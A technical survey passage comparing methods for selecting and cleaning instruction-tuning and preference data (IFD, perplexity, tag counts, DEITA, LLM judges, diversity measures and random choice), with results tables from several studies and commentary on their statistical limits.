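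In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared 18 measures of the quality and diversity of whole datasets in six fields. They trained three models on each dataset and averaged the correlations. The absolute correlation between n-gram variety and the models' results was 0.02 for general text, 0.08 for mathematics and 0.01 for science, and between 0.28 and 0.40 for medicine, finance and law. For the BERT version of the Vendi score, a measure based on embeddings, the correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.54. The Vendi score took 459 seconds per dataset, compared with one second for the n-gram measure.

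Neither measure was a reliable guide. Each field had only 8 to 14 datasets, so a correlation for a single model had to reach between 0.53 and 0.71 to be statistically significant. Liang and colleagues also found that many measures changed sign from one field or model to another. Like the earlier test, theirs scored n-grams within each example and averaged the scores, so it also provides little evidence about repetition between requests.

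Two other experiments measured variety across requests, with opposite results. In *From Macro to Micro*, more varied tokens in the requests lowered the scores. Li and colleagues suggest that a model learns to follow requests partly from recurring wording, and that too much variety weakens this signal.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, found that models got higher scores from a reward model as the variety of n-grams in the training requests increased. They used human preference data, where each request has several ranked answers. The relation was roughly linear, but they also varied the size of the training sets, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data. They also generated new requests and found that adding those with the lowest Jaccard overlap with existing ones worked better than adding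 new requests at random.

The difference may arise because Li and colleagues chose sets with many different tokens, which can favour odd vocabulary, while a filter that only removes near-copies leaves most ordinary wording in place. Such a filter may also have little to remove, since, as *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) points out, carefully built pools contain few repeated examples. The variation that matters in these pools is in topics, tasks and users' intentions, which word overlap measures poorly.

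### What overlap can do in place of a judge

A word-overlap filter can replace a language-model judge for finding requests that repeat each other's wording. Having a judge compare every pair of requests in Alpaca would take 1.35 billion calls. A judge would be better at recognising paraphrases, but embeddings can catch many of them with less computation.

Word overlap between requests provides no information about the answers. An expert on the Self-Instruct team checked 200 requests that had passed the filter, along with one answer to each. The expert found that 92 percent of the requests described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the answers were correct and acceptable. The team's one rule that used the answers removed examples with the same input but different outputs. Such a rule can find contradictions without a judge, but only when a question occurs more than once.

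If two near-copies have different answers, an overlap filter keeps whichever comes first, even if that answer is wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* avoids this by sorting the pool by quality and complexity scores before it removes similar examples, so the filter keeps the copy with the better score.

Song and colleagues' results suggest that better answers can improve a model more than additional requests. They trained LLaMA-7B on 24,000 requests, each with the better of two answers, and the model's average reward score was 54.63. With 12,000 requests and the best of four answers, it was 56.13. A reward model ranked the answers in both cases. They ran each experiment only once, but most of their other settings gave the same result.

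No published study appears to have compared a selection by Jaccard overlap directly with a judge's selection. Song and colleagues compared their overlap-based selection only with random choice. A more useful experiment would add an overlap filter to a judge's selection and measure the improvement, because the two methods remove different kinds of bad examples. Han and Huang came closest to this when they tested a rule that excludes similar requests, but they used embeddings instead of words and a score based on IFD instead of a judge's grades.

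## All the signals tested on the same data

Results from separate papers can't be combined into one ranking, because their data pools, budgets and target models differ. A few teams have tested many signals on the same pool with the same training recipe. Most of these teams were also promoting their own method, so their ranking of the other methods is more informative than the size of the winning method's lead.

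### The DEITA comparison

In 2023, *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* introduced DEITA, a method that selects data by complexity, quality and diversity. Its team first tested existing signals one at a time on two pools. The stronger pool holds about 306,000 examples from WizardLM, UltraChat and ShareGPT, the same mix that Lu and colleagues used for InsTag. The weaker pool holds 100,000 examples, about half from Alpaca and the rest from Dolly, Open Assistant and FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions.

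The team trained the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 6,000 examples chosen by each selector, and GPT-4 scored each resulting model's answers on MT-Bench. Grading a whole pool with ChatGPT would have cost too much, so the selectors that directly call ChatGPT chose from 50,000 random examples in each pool. The team also ran its own scorers on samples of that size.

| Selector | Chose from | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
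|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Whole pool | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest requests | Whole pool | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest answers | Whole pool | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest response perplexity | Whole pool | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | Whole pool | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Highest tag count | Whole pool | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| ChatGPT's grade for difficulty | 50,000 | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| ChatGPT's grade for accuracy | 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
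| ChatGPT's count of the request's parts | 50,000 | 5.65 | 4.82 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 50,000 | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| DEITA's quality score | 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA's complexity score | Whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| DEITA's quality score | Whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

High perplexity was the worst signal on both pools. The team looked into why and found that examples with high perplexity typically had very short answers.

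IFD matched random choice on the stronger pool but scored 2.5 points below it on the weaker one. The paper doesn't explain why. It describes keeping the examples with the highest scores and doesn't mention discarding those above 1. If the team skipped that step, they would have picked the mismatched pairs first, and a pool of uneven quality probably contains more of them.

Tag count was the best of the existing signals on the stronger pool, but it did no better than random selection on the weaker pool.

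ChatGPT's direct grades did worse than random choice in all four tests. The smaller sample was a handicap, since the same restriction lowered the results of DEITA's own scorers by 0.28 to 0.54 points. But random choice does no better with a larger pool, so the restriction can't explain why the grades did worse than random choice. On the stronger pool, DEITA's scorers beat random choice only when they could take the top 2 percent of the whole pool, not when they took the top 12 percent of a 50,000-example sample.

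Small gaps in the table may be noise. In a separate test of diversity, the team kept only examples with near-average scores for complexity and quality, and random choice from the weaker pool then scored 4.34 instead of 4.93. The restriction may have caused some of that drop, but one training run per selector is too few to establish differences of a few tenths. In the same test, tag coverage scored 6.10 against 5.82 for random choice on the stronger pool, and 4.46 against 4.34 on the weaker one. The losses from perplexity, and from IFD on the weaker pool, are much larger than any of these differences.

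### How DEITA learns its scores

DEITA's complexity scorer is a small model that imitates ChatGPT's comparisons:

1. Take 2,000 random requests from Alpaca.
2. Have ChatGPT rewrite each one five times in succession, making it harder each time by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, using more specific concepts or requiring more steps of reasoning.
3. Show ChatGPT the versions of a request together, and have it rank and score them.
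4. Train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict the score from the request alone.
5. Score every request in the pool with this model.

The team trained a quality scorer the same way, except ChatGPT rewrote the answers to make them more helpful, relevant, detailed or creative.

Showing ChatGPT all the versions of a request together reduces ties. When it graded four versions of a request for a birthday wish separately, it gave them 8, 8, 7 and 8 out of 10 for difficulty. When it saw them side by side, it gave them 1, 2, 4 and 6 on the ranking scale. The first and last versions got the same separate grade even though the last was far more demanding, asking for personal memories and details about the recipient's favourite kind of animal.

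The quality scores can favor longer answers that are hardly more informative, and ranking doesn't fix this. One prompt is a request for the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. Across four published versions of the answer, the description of the book grows longer and more enthusiastic but adds almost no facts, and ChatGPT's score rises from 2 to 5. A model trained on such comparisons will learn to reward elaboration. The comparisons give it little information about whether the book exists, so the method loses much of the judge's ability to reject a fluent but false answer.

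DEITA takes fewer resources than a judge but more than a cheap filter. The amount of ChatGPT use doesn't grow with the pool, but two 7-billion-parameter models must then score the pool. By the operation counts used earlier for IFD, scoring the stronger pool takes roughly one and a half to three times as much computation as training the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of average length for six epochs. Computing IFD with GPT-2 would take a small fraction of the computation DEITA needs for scoring.

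The full method ranks examples by the product of the two scores, then skips any whose embeddings are very similar to those already chosen. It adds up the scores of all the turns in a conversation. Like tag count, it therefore favours long conversations, which may help on MT-Bench because that test also has several turns.

A model trained on 6,000 examples that DEITA selected from the stronger pool scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random selection and 6.09 for the InsTag method. About 3,000 examples were enough to match training on the whole pool. The lead over random selection was larger with Mistral-7B, which scored 7.22 when trained on 6,000 selected examples and 5.89 when trained on 10,000 random ones.

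Other tests gave less decisive results. Four colleagues of the team compared DEITA's answers with those of the random-choice model on 100 requests. DEITA had 34 wins, 43 ties and 23 losses, a winning score of 1.11 with a standard error of about 0.07. On four benchmarks with fixed answers, the LLaMA model trained on 10,000 chosen examples averaged 4.1 points more than the random-choice model, mostly because it scored 13 points higher on MMLU, at 60.6. That score may be an error, because the newer LLaMA-2 of the same size reached only 55.3 after training on DEITA's selection. Without MMLU, the lead is 1.1 points.

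### A comparison on discarded examples

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, tested more selectors on newer target models. They proposed rebuilding the examples that a filter would throw away, as an alternative to selection, so all their selectors had to choose from examples that a judge had already graded poorly.

The team started with about 301,000 examples from Alpaca, WizardLM, Dolly, Open Assistant and FLAN. They graded the examples with GPT-4o-mini and corrected the grades, following DS², which two team members had helped develop. The corrected grade was 3 to 5 for 131,247 examples. Another 123,786 with a grade of 0 to 2 remained after the team removed code, tables and other material that depends on its layout.

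Yang and colleagues' own method uses GPT-4o-mini to combine low-graded examples into new ones, check the results against a list of requirements and repair those that fail. It produced 54,888 examples, and each rival selector chose the same number from the 123,786. They trained three models for five epochs on each set. The table shows average scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, BBH and TyDiQA, a test of question answering in several languages. Qwen's averages leave out TruthfulQA. The last column gives the difference from random choice, averaged over the three models.

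| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 46.1 | 46.5 | 59.7 | −5.9 |
| All low-graded examples | 45.7 | 51.8 | 65.2 | −2.4 |
| All high-graded examples | 50.3 | 56.0 | 68.0 | +1.5 |
| Full pool | 48.7 | 56.8 | 68.8 | +1.5 |
| **54,888 low-graded examples, chosen by:** | | | | |
| Random choice | 48.3 | 54.7 | 66.9 | – |
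| Highest perplexity | 45.4 | 52.4 | 65.7 | −2.1 |
| Highest IFD | 42.2 | 49.8 | 59.4 | −6.2 |
| IFD from GPT-2 (Superfiltering) | 45.6 | 54.2 | 64.7 | −1.8 |
| Judge's grades (AlpaGasus) | 48.8 | 52.3 | 63.9 | −1.6 |
| DEITA | 44.8 | 55.8 | 65.9 | −1.1 |
| DEITA with the corrected grades | 47.8 | 56.8 | 65.3 | 0.0 |
| DS² | 48.5 | 55.8 | 66.6 | +0.3 |
| Most typical examples, by embedding | 46.3 | 52.8 | 67.2 | −1.2 |
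| Longest examples | 42.7 | 57.0 | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| Similarity to the test tasks (RDS+) | 45.3 | 50.8 | 64.5 | −3.1 |
| RDS+, best result for each test | 48.0 | 55.4 | 65.2 | −0.4 |
| Gradients on the test tasks (LESS) | 49.7 | 56.8 | 66.7 | +1.1 |
| **54,888 rebuilt examples** | 52.2 | 57.4 | 69.3 | +3.0 |

No selector beat random choice for all three models. High perplexity and both forms of IFD did worse than random choice on all three. LESS came closest to beating it consistently, but it used sample questions from each benchmark to choose a separate training set for that benchmark. Apart from RDS+, the other signals had no such information, and RDS+ still did worse than random choice. The second row for RDS+ takes the best score on each test from several training sets after the fact, so it doesn't show what a developer could have achieved by selecting data in advance.

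Compared with training on randomly chosen data, selecting by IFD lowered scores most on TyDiQA, by 13 to 18 points, and also lowered them by 5 to 14 points on MMLU. The pool's make-up may explain part of this. FLAN supplied a third of the original examples, with requests averaging 304 tokens and answers averaging 28. IFD is low when the request contains the answer, so selecting for high IFD would discard many examples of giving a short, exact answer, which is what TyDiQA tests. Another possible explanation is that the selection included mismatched pairs, since Yang and colleagues, like the DEITA team, describe ranking by IFD without mentioning the cutoff at 1.

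IFD scores computed with GPT-2 gave better results than the standard version for every target model, by 3.4 to 5.3 points. In the Superfiltering experiments on Alpaca, selecting data with the larger model's scores had worked better. A larger scoring model therefore doesn't seem to be better for every pool.

The comparison disadvantages judges more than the other signals. GPT-4o-mini had already separated the good examples from the bad, and the judge-based methods then had to find differences among the ones it had rejected. In the AlpaGasus row, the same model gave its top grade to 55,530 examples, so only 642 of them had to be removed at random to reach the budget. DS² had beaten random choice by up to four points when it could select from all of a similar pool.

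Two other rows test the judge more directly by comparing high-graded and low-graded sets of nearly the same size. Models trained on the high-graded set averaged 4.6, 4.2 and 2.8 points more. GPT-4o-mini's grades therefore separated more useful data from less useful data, although some of the gap could be because code and tables were removed from only the low-graded set. The table doesn't include a random selection of about 131,000 examples from the full pool, so it can't show how much a developer would gain by using the grades.

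DEITA's published quality scorer gave the single-turn examples in the pool the same score of 3, so complexity determined their ranking. Replacing that score with the corrected grades helped Mistral and Llama but not Qwen. The scorer learned from rewritten Alpaca examples and may not transfer well to other pools.

Most rows come from a single training run, and the repeated runs show how much chance can matter. Yang and colleagues trained Mistral on the full pool twice, and the two runs differed by about 15 points on MMLU and almost 4 points in their average scores. Llama's two averages differed by about 2 points. The results for the longest examples also suggest instability, because they gave Llama the best average of any selection but left Mistral with 25.4 percent on MMLU, about the score from guessing among four options. Most gaps between neighbouring rows are therefore too small to interpret.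 IFD's deficit is large and appears with all three models, so it's unlikely to be chance.

The rebuilt examples had the highest average for each model, but for Llama the lead over the longest examples was only 0.4 points. GPT-4o-mini's better writing alone doesn't explain the gain, because having it rewrite low-graded examples one at a time gave averages of 46.1, 52.7 and 61.9, all below the averages for randomly chosen examples. A model trained on a set with many flawed answers can evidently still score well on these benchmarks, since only 18 of the 30 rebuilt examples the team checked by hand had faithful and consistent answers, and only 14 met all five criteria.

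### Cleaning preference data

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 filters on a related task, cleaning preference data. In this data, each request has two answers and a label marking the better one. Developers use it after instruction tuning to make a model more likely to give the kind of answer that was preferred. Labels can be wrong, and both answers can be bad, so a filter has to find the comparisons that would train the model to give bad answers.

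Yeh and Li applied each filter to four datasets. They first tuned Llama3-8B on the preferred answers and then trained it on the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the trained model's answers. The scales differ between datasets, so scores can only be compared within a column.

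| Filter | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Majority vote of six reward models | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Tag count | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Tag coverage | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| IFD of the preferred answer | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difference in IFD between the answers | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |

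The majority vote did best on all four datasets. It removes a comparison when more than half of the reward models score the answer labelled as worse above the other one. Yeh and Li helped introduce this method in earlier work. A single GPT-4o judge improved three datasets and harmed the fourth. Both tag filters also improved three, and they beat the judge on every dataset except UltraFeedback.

Filtering by the IFD of the preferred answer lowered the score on every dataset. The last filter in the table subtracts the rejected answer's IFD from the preferred answer's and removes the examples with the lowest results. It did much better, raising the score on two datasets. These IFD results are somewhat inflated because Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the data and reported the percentage that worked best.

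Both tag filters kept 6,000 requests from every dataset, which is 4 percent of Anthropic-HH but 69 percent of HelpSteer2. The benchmark has no random selection of 6,000 for comparison, so the gain on Anthropic-HH could come from training on less of a noisy dataset rather than from the tags. Looking at requests may still help. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 examples that the majority vote had marked as unreliable, and many had poor requests, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a demand for product descriptions with no information about the products. A greeting should get few tags, so a filter based on tag count would probably remove it.

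A judge that must pick the better answer has trouble when both are harmful. Yeh and Li note that GPT-4o then agrees with the label about half the time by chance, and those examples stay in. Six reward models are more likely to disagree with one another. The judge's trouble is due as much to the prompt as to the judge itself, and a prompt that also let it reject both answers might work better.

The results also depend on the target model and the evaluator. With four other target models, tag count raised the reward score in only 7 of 16 cases, compared with 11 for the majority vote. When a different reward model evaluated the answers for PKU-SafeRLHF, IFD of the preferred answer went from slightly worse than no cleaning to the best of all the filters. Most filters look better in GPT-4o's comparisons, but these count a tie as a success, so two equally good models would score above 50 percent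 if there were any ties.

Tagging had no advantage in time or money here. Cleaning Anthropic-HH's 160,800 examples with the tagger took more than 24 hours, though faster software would have reduced this. Computing IFD with Llama3-8B and running the majority vote each took under 6 hours on four graphics processors. GPT-4o cost about $350.

### The same pattern in the gradients

The experiments above disagree about which signals work, but different signals might still favour examples that affect a model in similar ways. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such a similarity in the gradients. Two members of the team had also helped develop IFD.

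An example's gradient tells the training program how to change the model's weights to reduce the loss on that example. For one weight matrix, the gradient is also a matrix, G. Singular value decomposition splits G into separate directions of change, and the singular value σ_j gives the size of the change in direction j. Li and colleagues summarise these values in two ways:

$$\text{nuclear norm}=\sum_j\sigma_j \qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big),\quad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k\sigma_k}$$

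The nuclear norm measures the total size of the change, and the effective rank measures how many directions it is spread across. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97 percent of the total and the others for 1 percent each, the effective rank is 1.18.

For each of four signals, the team took the 200 highest-scoring and 200 lowest-scoring examples in WizardLM and computed their gradients in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the results for the query weight matrices, averaged over the model's attention layers.

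| Signal | Nuclear norm, highest 200 | Nuclear norm, lowest 200 | Effective rank, highest 200 | Effective rank, lowest 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 1.4 | 4.6 | 131.9 | 12.7 |
| Tag count | 1.9 | 3.2 | 141.2 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o's difficulty rating | 1.9 | 2.7 | 133.2 | 20.0 |
| Reward model's score | 1.2 | 3.6 | 131.4 | 38.6 |

For all four signals, high-scoring examples produce smaller gradients, spread over many more directions. Li and colleagues interpret the smaller gradients as a sign that good data fit what the model already knows, and the wider spread, measured as effective rank, as a sign of richer updates. They conclude that the gradients unify the different measures of quality.

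The length of the examples could produce the same pattern. Each token contributes a matrix of rank 1 to the gradient, so an example's effective rank can't exceed its number of tokens, and a 13-token example could never reach 130, however good it was. The loss is also an average over the answer's tokens, and in a long answer their contributions partly cancel, which makes the total change smaller. Li and colleagues chose the groups by score alone, without matching them for length. Answers tend to be longer in examples with high IFD, and probably also when the request is difficult or has many tags.

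The pattern is weaker in Magpie, where the team used 300,000 examples that Magpie's developers had already filtered for quality. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, examples with the highest and lowest difficulty or tag count had almost equal nuclear norms. The order reversed for IFD, with a norm of 1.6 for the highest-scoring examples and 1.2 for the lowest. High-scoring examples still had a higher effective rank, but the gap was smaller (117.5 against 99.1 for IFD). Li and colleagues suggest that the size of the gradient stops reflecting quality once the data are clean enough. Another possibility is that answers in the filtered set differ less in length.

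Even if length explained none of the pattern, the signals wouldn't be interchangeable. Li and colleagues compared only the two extremes of each ranking, while a developer who keeps 5 or 10 percent of a pool also needs the right order among the thousands of examples in between. Two signals can also select entirely different examples that produce similar gradients. The team didn't train models on the groups they compared, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether gradient statistics can select data. In the DEITA experiment, a model trained on examples selected from the weaker pool by tag count scored 4.98 on MT-Bench, and one trained on examples selected by IFD scored 2.46.

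## Selection from a million examples: the challenge from random choice

The comparisons above used pools of at most about 300,000 examples. Xia and colleagues tested whether the low-compute signals still work on larger and more varied pools, and concluded that random choice does nearly as well as anything else. Their results are strong evidence against IFD on such pools, but much weaker evidence about judges.

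### Six methods against five random draws

Xia and colleagues selected data from two pools, OpenHermes 2.5 and the English part of WildChat, which has about 440,000 conversations. They used each method to choose 10,000 examples from each pool, then trained Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B on every selection for three epochs. They also drew 10,000 examples at random five times. Most studies train on a single random draw, so there is no way to tell how much their results would vary between draws.

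The team tested only methods that need no model stronger than the target model. These were IFD, cross-entropy, the gradient method LESS and three others. SelectIT has the target model grade each example from 1 to 5, and lowers the grade if the model's confidence is low or if rewording the grading prompt changes the result. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds examples whose embeddings are far from those already chosen. ZIP selects sets of examples that a file-compression program can't shrink much, since repetitive text compresses well.

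The cross-entropy score differs from response perplexity in an important way. Perplexity uses the average loss per token, but Xia and colleagues' formula adds up the losses:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The sum covers all n tokens of the request and answer, so it grows with length. Choosing the examples with the highest sums therefore favours long answers, whereas choosing those with the highest perplexities favours short ones.

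The table gives each model's average over six scores: BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU, and a strict and a lenient score on IFEval.

| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |
| Random, worst to best draw | 57.04–59.26 | 51.64–54.01 | 58.52–59.55 | 52.79–54.35 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
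| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |

IFD did worse than every random draw in three of the four settings. With Qwen2 on OpenHermes, most of the loss was on MMLU, where the model scored 56.7 after training on the IFD selection and at least 67.9 after any random draw. After training on the IFD selection, Qwen2 solved more HumanEval programming problems than after any random draw, while Llama3 solved fewer.

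Selection by cross-entropy scored below every random draw on OpenHermes. On WildChat, it beat all five random draws with Qwen2 and four of the five with Llama3. Its poor result with Qwen2 on OpenHermes was due to one benchmark, GSM8K. The model solved 55 percent of those problems, compared with an average of 83 percent after random selection and 72 percent before any tuning. On the other five scores, it averaged 53.8, slightly above the 53.2 for random selection.

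ZIP came closest to succeeding. On WildChat, it beat every random draw with both models and scored more than a point above the random average, but its results on OpenHermes were ordinary.

### Why IFD picks short requests

Xia and colleagues found that the requests in the examples IFD selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens. They attribute this to the tendency of short texts to have very high perplexity. That would explain a preference for short answers better than one for short requests, and IFD already partly corrects for this tendency.

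A better explanation is the limited information in a short request, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The request raises the answer's probability by the same factor as the answer raises the request's. Since no probability can exceed 1, that factor is at most 1/p(Q). For the original form of IFD, which divides losses, this gives a lower limit:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q,A)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\log p(Q)}{\log p(A)}$$

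Suppose an answer has 300 tokens and an average loss of 1.5 without the request, for a total of 450. If the request has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, its total is 30, so the IFD can't be lower than 1 − 30/450, or 0.93. If the request has 200 tokens with an average loss of 2, its total is 400, and the IFD could be as low as 0.11. (Real language models follow Bayes' rule only approximately, so the limit is approximate too.)

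A long answer to a short request gets a high score regardless of how well it fits the request. Requests that include an article to summarise or a program to correct are at a disadvantage, even when the task is hard. This bias matters less in Alpaca, where most requests are a sentence or two long. In a pool drawn from 16 sources, it can exclude whole kinds of task.

### Choosing within clusters

Xia and colleagues suspected that the highest-scoring examples also resemble one another, so that a filter loses variety that a random draw would keep. They didn't measure this directly, but they sorted OpenHermes into clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, and took the highest-scoring examples from each.

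| Signal | Qwen2, whole pool | Qwen2, within clusters | Llama3, whole pool | Llama3, within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 55.13 | 54.60 | 48.69 | 51.07 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 57.24 | 47.59 | 52.52 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 56.39 | 50.79 | 51.26 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 58.02 | 51.79 | 51.57 |
| Random, average of five | 58.11 | – | 53.00 | – |

Picking the top scorers within each cluster helped cross-entropy with both models, but with Qwen2 the whole gain came from GSM8K, where accuracy recovered to 81 percent. Clustering helped IFD only with Llama3. Even with clustering, none of the four signals reached the average for random selection with either model.

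The team concludes that diversity matters more than quality. Their results with 50,000 WildChat examples don't fit this well. Clustering lowered the average score for cross-entropy by 1.7 points with Qwen2 and 1.8 with Llama3, though it raised the average for IFD by 1.3 points with Qwen2. The IFD figure for Llama3 is unreliable, because the results for IFD, LESS and SelectIT without clustering are identical to those for 10,000 examples on every benchmark, which suggests a copying error.

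This finding is compatible with the first IFD paper's, though the two seem to conflict. Li and colleagues clustered Alpaca's requests, sampled from each cluster without using any score, and got models about as good as those trained on random pairs. A random draw already contains most clusters in roughly the right proportions, so clustering adds little to it. Clustering can help only when a score has distorted the selection, as cross-entropy did on OpenHermes.

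Later findings on the value of variety also conflict. Pandia and colleagues cut Tülu 3 to 50,000 examples and trained OLMo 2 7B on subsets of these. Choosing examples to cover all regions of the embedding space was the only method that consistently matched training on all 50,000 on MMLU and BBH, in some cases with 5 percent of the data. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that, for models that reason at length, taking questions from the one or two best sources worked better than mixing 8 or 16. Their tests covered only mathematics, programming and science, so a narrow set of sources could suit every test.

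### How far the conclusion holds

Xia and colleagues' significance test can't support the claim that no method beats random choice. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks two groups of scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They applied it to scores from different benchmarks, which range from about 33 on IFEval to 83 on GSM8K, so a method that gained a point on every benchmark would hardly change the ranks. Testing the averages would not have helped, because even a method that beats all five random draws gets a p-value of 1/6.

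On OpenHermes, the averages of the random draws have a standard deviation of 0.8 points for Qwen2 and 0.9 for Llama3. IFD fell short of the random mean by 3.0 and 4.3 points respectively, which is too much to attribute to lucky draws. But a method with a true advantage of one point could easily have looked no better than random choice in a single run.

The team also changed several methods to fit the larger pools:

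- For IFD, they made 1,000 clusters instead of 100 before briefly training the scoring model. If they still took ten examples from each, the model saw 10,000 examples, and Li and colleagues had found that too much of this training made the selection worse. They also don't mention discarding scores above 1.
- For LESS, they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target instead of a particular task, so it looked for data that help with typical examples.
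- DiverseEvol normally adds one example at a time and then recalculates the distances. That would have taken more than a terabyte of memory, so the team added each round's examples all at once, which can let in several near-copies together.

The choice of tests may also have lowered IFD's scores. None of the benchmarks measures the quality of open-ended conversation, and the two IFEval scores make up a third of the average. IFD had done best on Alpaca when people or GPT-4 compared whole answers.

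The experiment's most important gap is that no strong model graded the data. Xia and colleagues ruled this out as too expensive for pools of this size, though ChatGPT's grades for a million pairs would cost only about $243. SelectIT, the method closest to a judge, mostly scored within the range of the random selections. But its graders were the target models themselves, in one case with the help of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none had been tuned to follow requests. Their failure to beat random choice is therefore little evidence about how a capable judge would perform.

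### From 200,000 examples to 5.8 million

Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of pool size more directly by selecting from both a pool of 5.8 million examples and a random subset of 200,000. The full pool contains everything that the developers of Tülu 2 had considered using, before they cut any source down. About 70 percent comes from OpenOrca and most of the rest from FLAN.

They trained Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores over seven tests. In the first two columns, the embedding methods and LESS chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each test. In the last column, every method chose one set for all seven.

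| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| Similarity by a small embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
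| Similarity by the target model (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

A larger pool offers more good examples, but high perplexity and IFD both did worse with it. One reason could be that 10,000 examples are the top 5 percent of the small pool but the top 0.17 percent of the large one, and the most extreme scores are the most likely to come from something odd about the example, such as a garbled answer. This can't fully explain IFD's result, though. IFD still came last with a selection of 326,000 examples, which is 5.6 percent of the large pool and about the share that worked on Alpaca.

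How IFD compared with random choice varied widely between tests. On SQuAD, which asks for short answers taken from a passage, the model trained on IFD's 326,000 examples scored 17.0, while random choice gave 81.5. On AlpacaEval, where an evaluator compares whole answers, IFD gave 57.4 and random choice 33.9. IFD also beat the mixture that Tülu 2's developers had assembled by hand, which scored 54.4. Without SQuAD, IFD would average 38.9, ordinary random choice 38.3 and balanced random choice 40.8.

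Part of the drop on SQuAD may come from wordy answers, because the score depends on matching the words of a short reference answer. IFD strongly favoured conversations from ShareGPT, which make up less than 2 percent of the pool, while selecting for high perplexity favoured FLAN, which has short answers. The team ran Li and colleagues' code, so an error in reimplementing the method is unlikely to explain the drop.

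The experiments in *MIG* show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, choosing the examples by IFD instead of at random raised the average on three conversational tests from 39.4 to 40.8, but lowered the average on six benchmarks with fixed answers from 64.3 to 61.3. Whether IFD beats random choice on a large pool therefore depends heavily on the kind of test used.

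RDS+ had the advantage of using sample questions from each test. Ivison and colleagues also tried it with questions from Arena Hard, a separate collection of difficult requests. This version averaged 50.4 on the Tülu 2 pool, close to the usual method's score. But when they used it to choose 939,000 examples from the corresponding Tülu 3 pool and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, the average was 67.3, compared with 74.6 for random choice.

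Random choice also did well with a newer and larger target model. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 70,000 examples chosen from a pool of two million, averaging five runs for each method. Random choice scored 82.58 over four benchmarks, compared with 82.60 for RDS+ and 81.87 for middle perplexity. With 100,000 examples, perplexity matched random choice.

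Shu and colleagues' own method scored higher, at 83.96 with 70,000 examples, and beat the full pool's 83.25. It works like RDS+ but first rescales the embeddings so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It still relies on similarity to the test questions, so it can't replace a general measure of quality.

### Judges on large pools

No published experiment appears to have compared a strong judge's choices from a whole million-example pool with several random draws. On smaller pools, the evidence for judges is mixed. Pang and colleagues gained about a point over random choice by taking the highest-graded examples from a pool of 300,000. Diddee and Ippolito had GPT-3.5 grade four pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples, and found that selecting by its grades didn't consistently beat random choice on AlpacaEval. DEITA, whose scorers imitate ChatGPT, was the only method that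 did.

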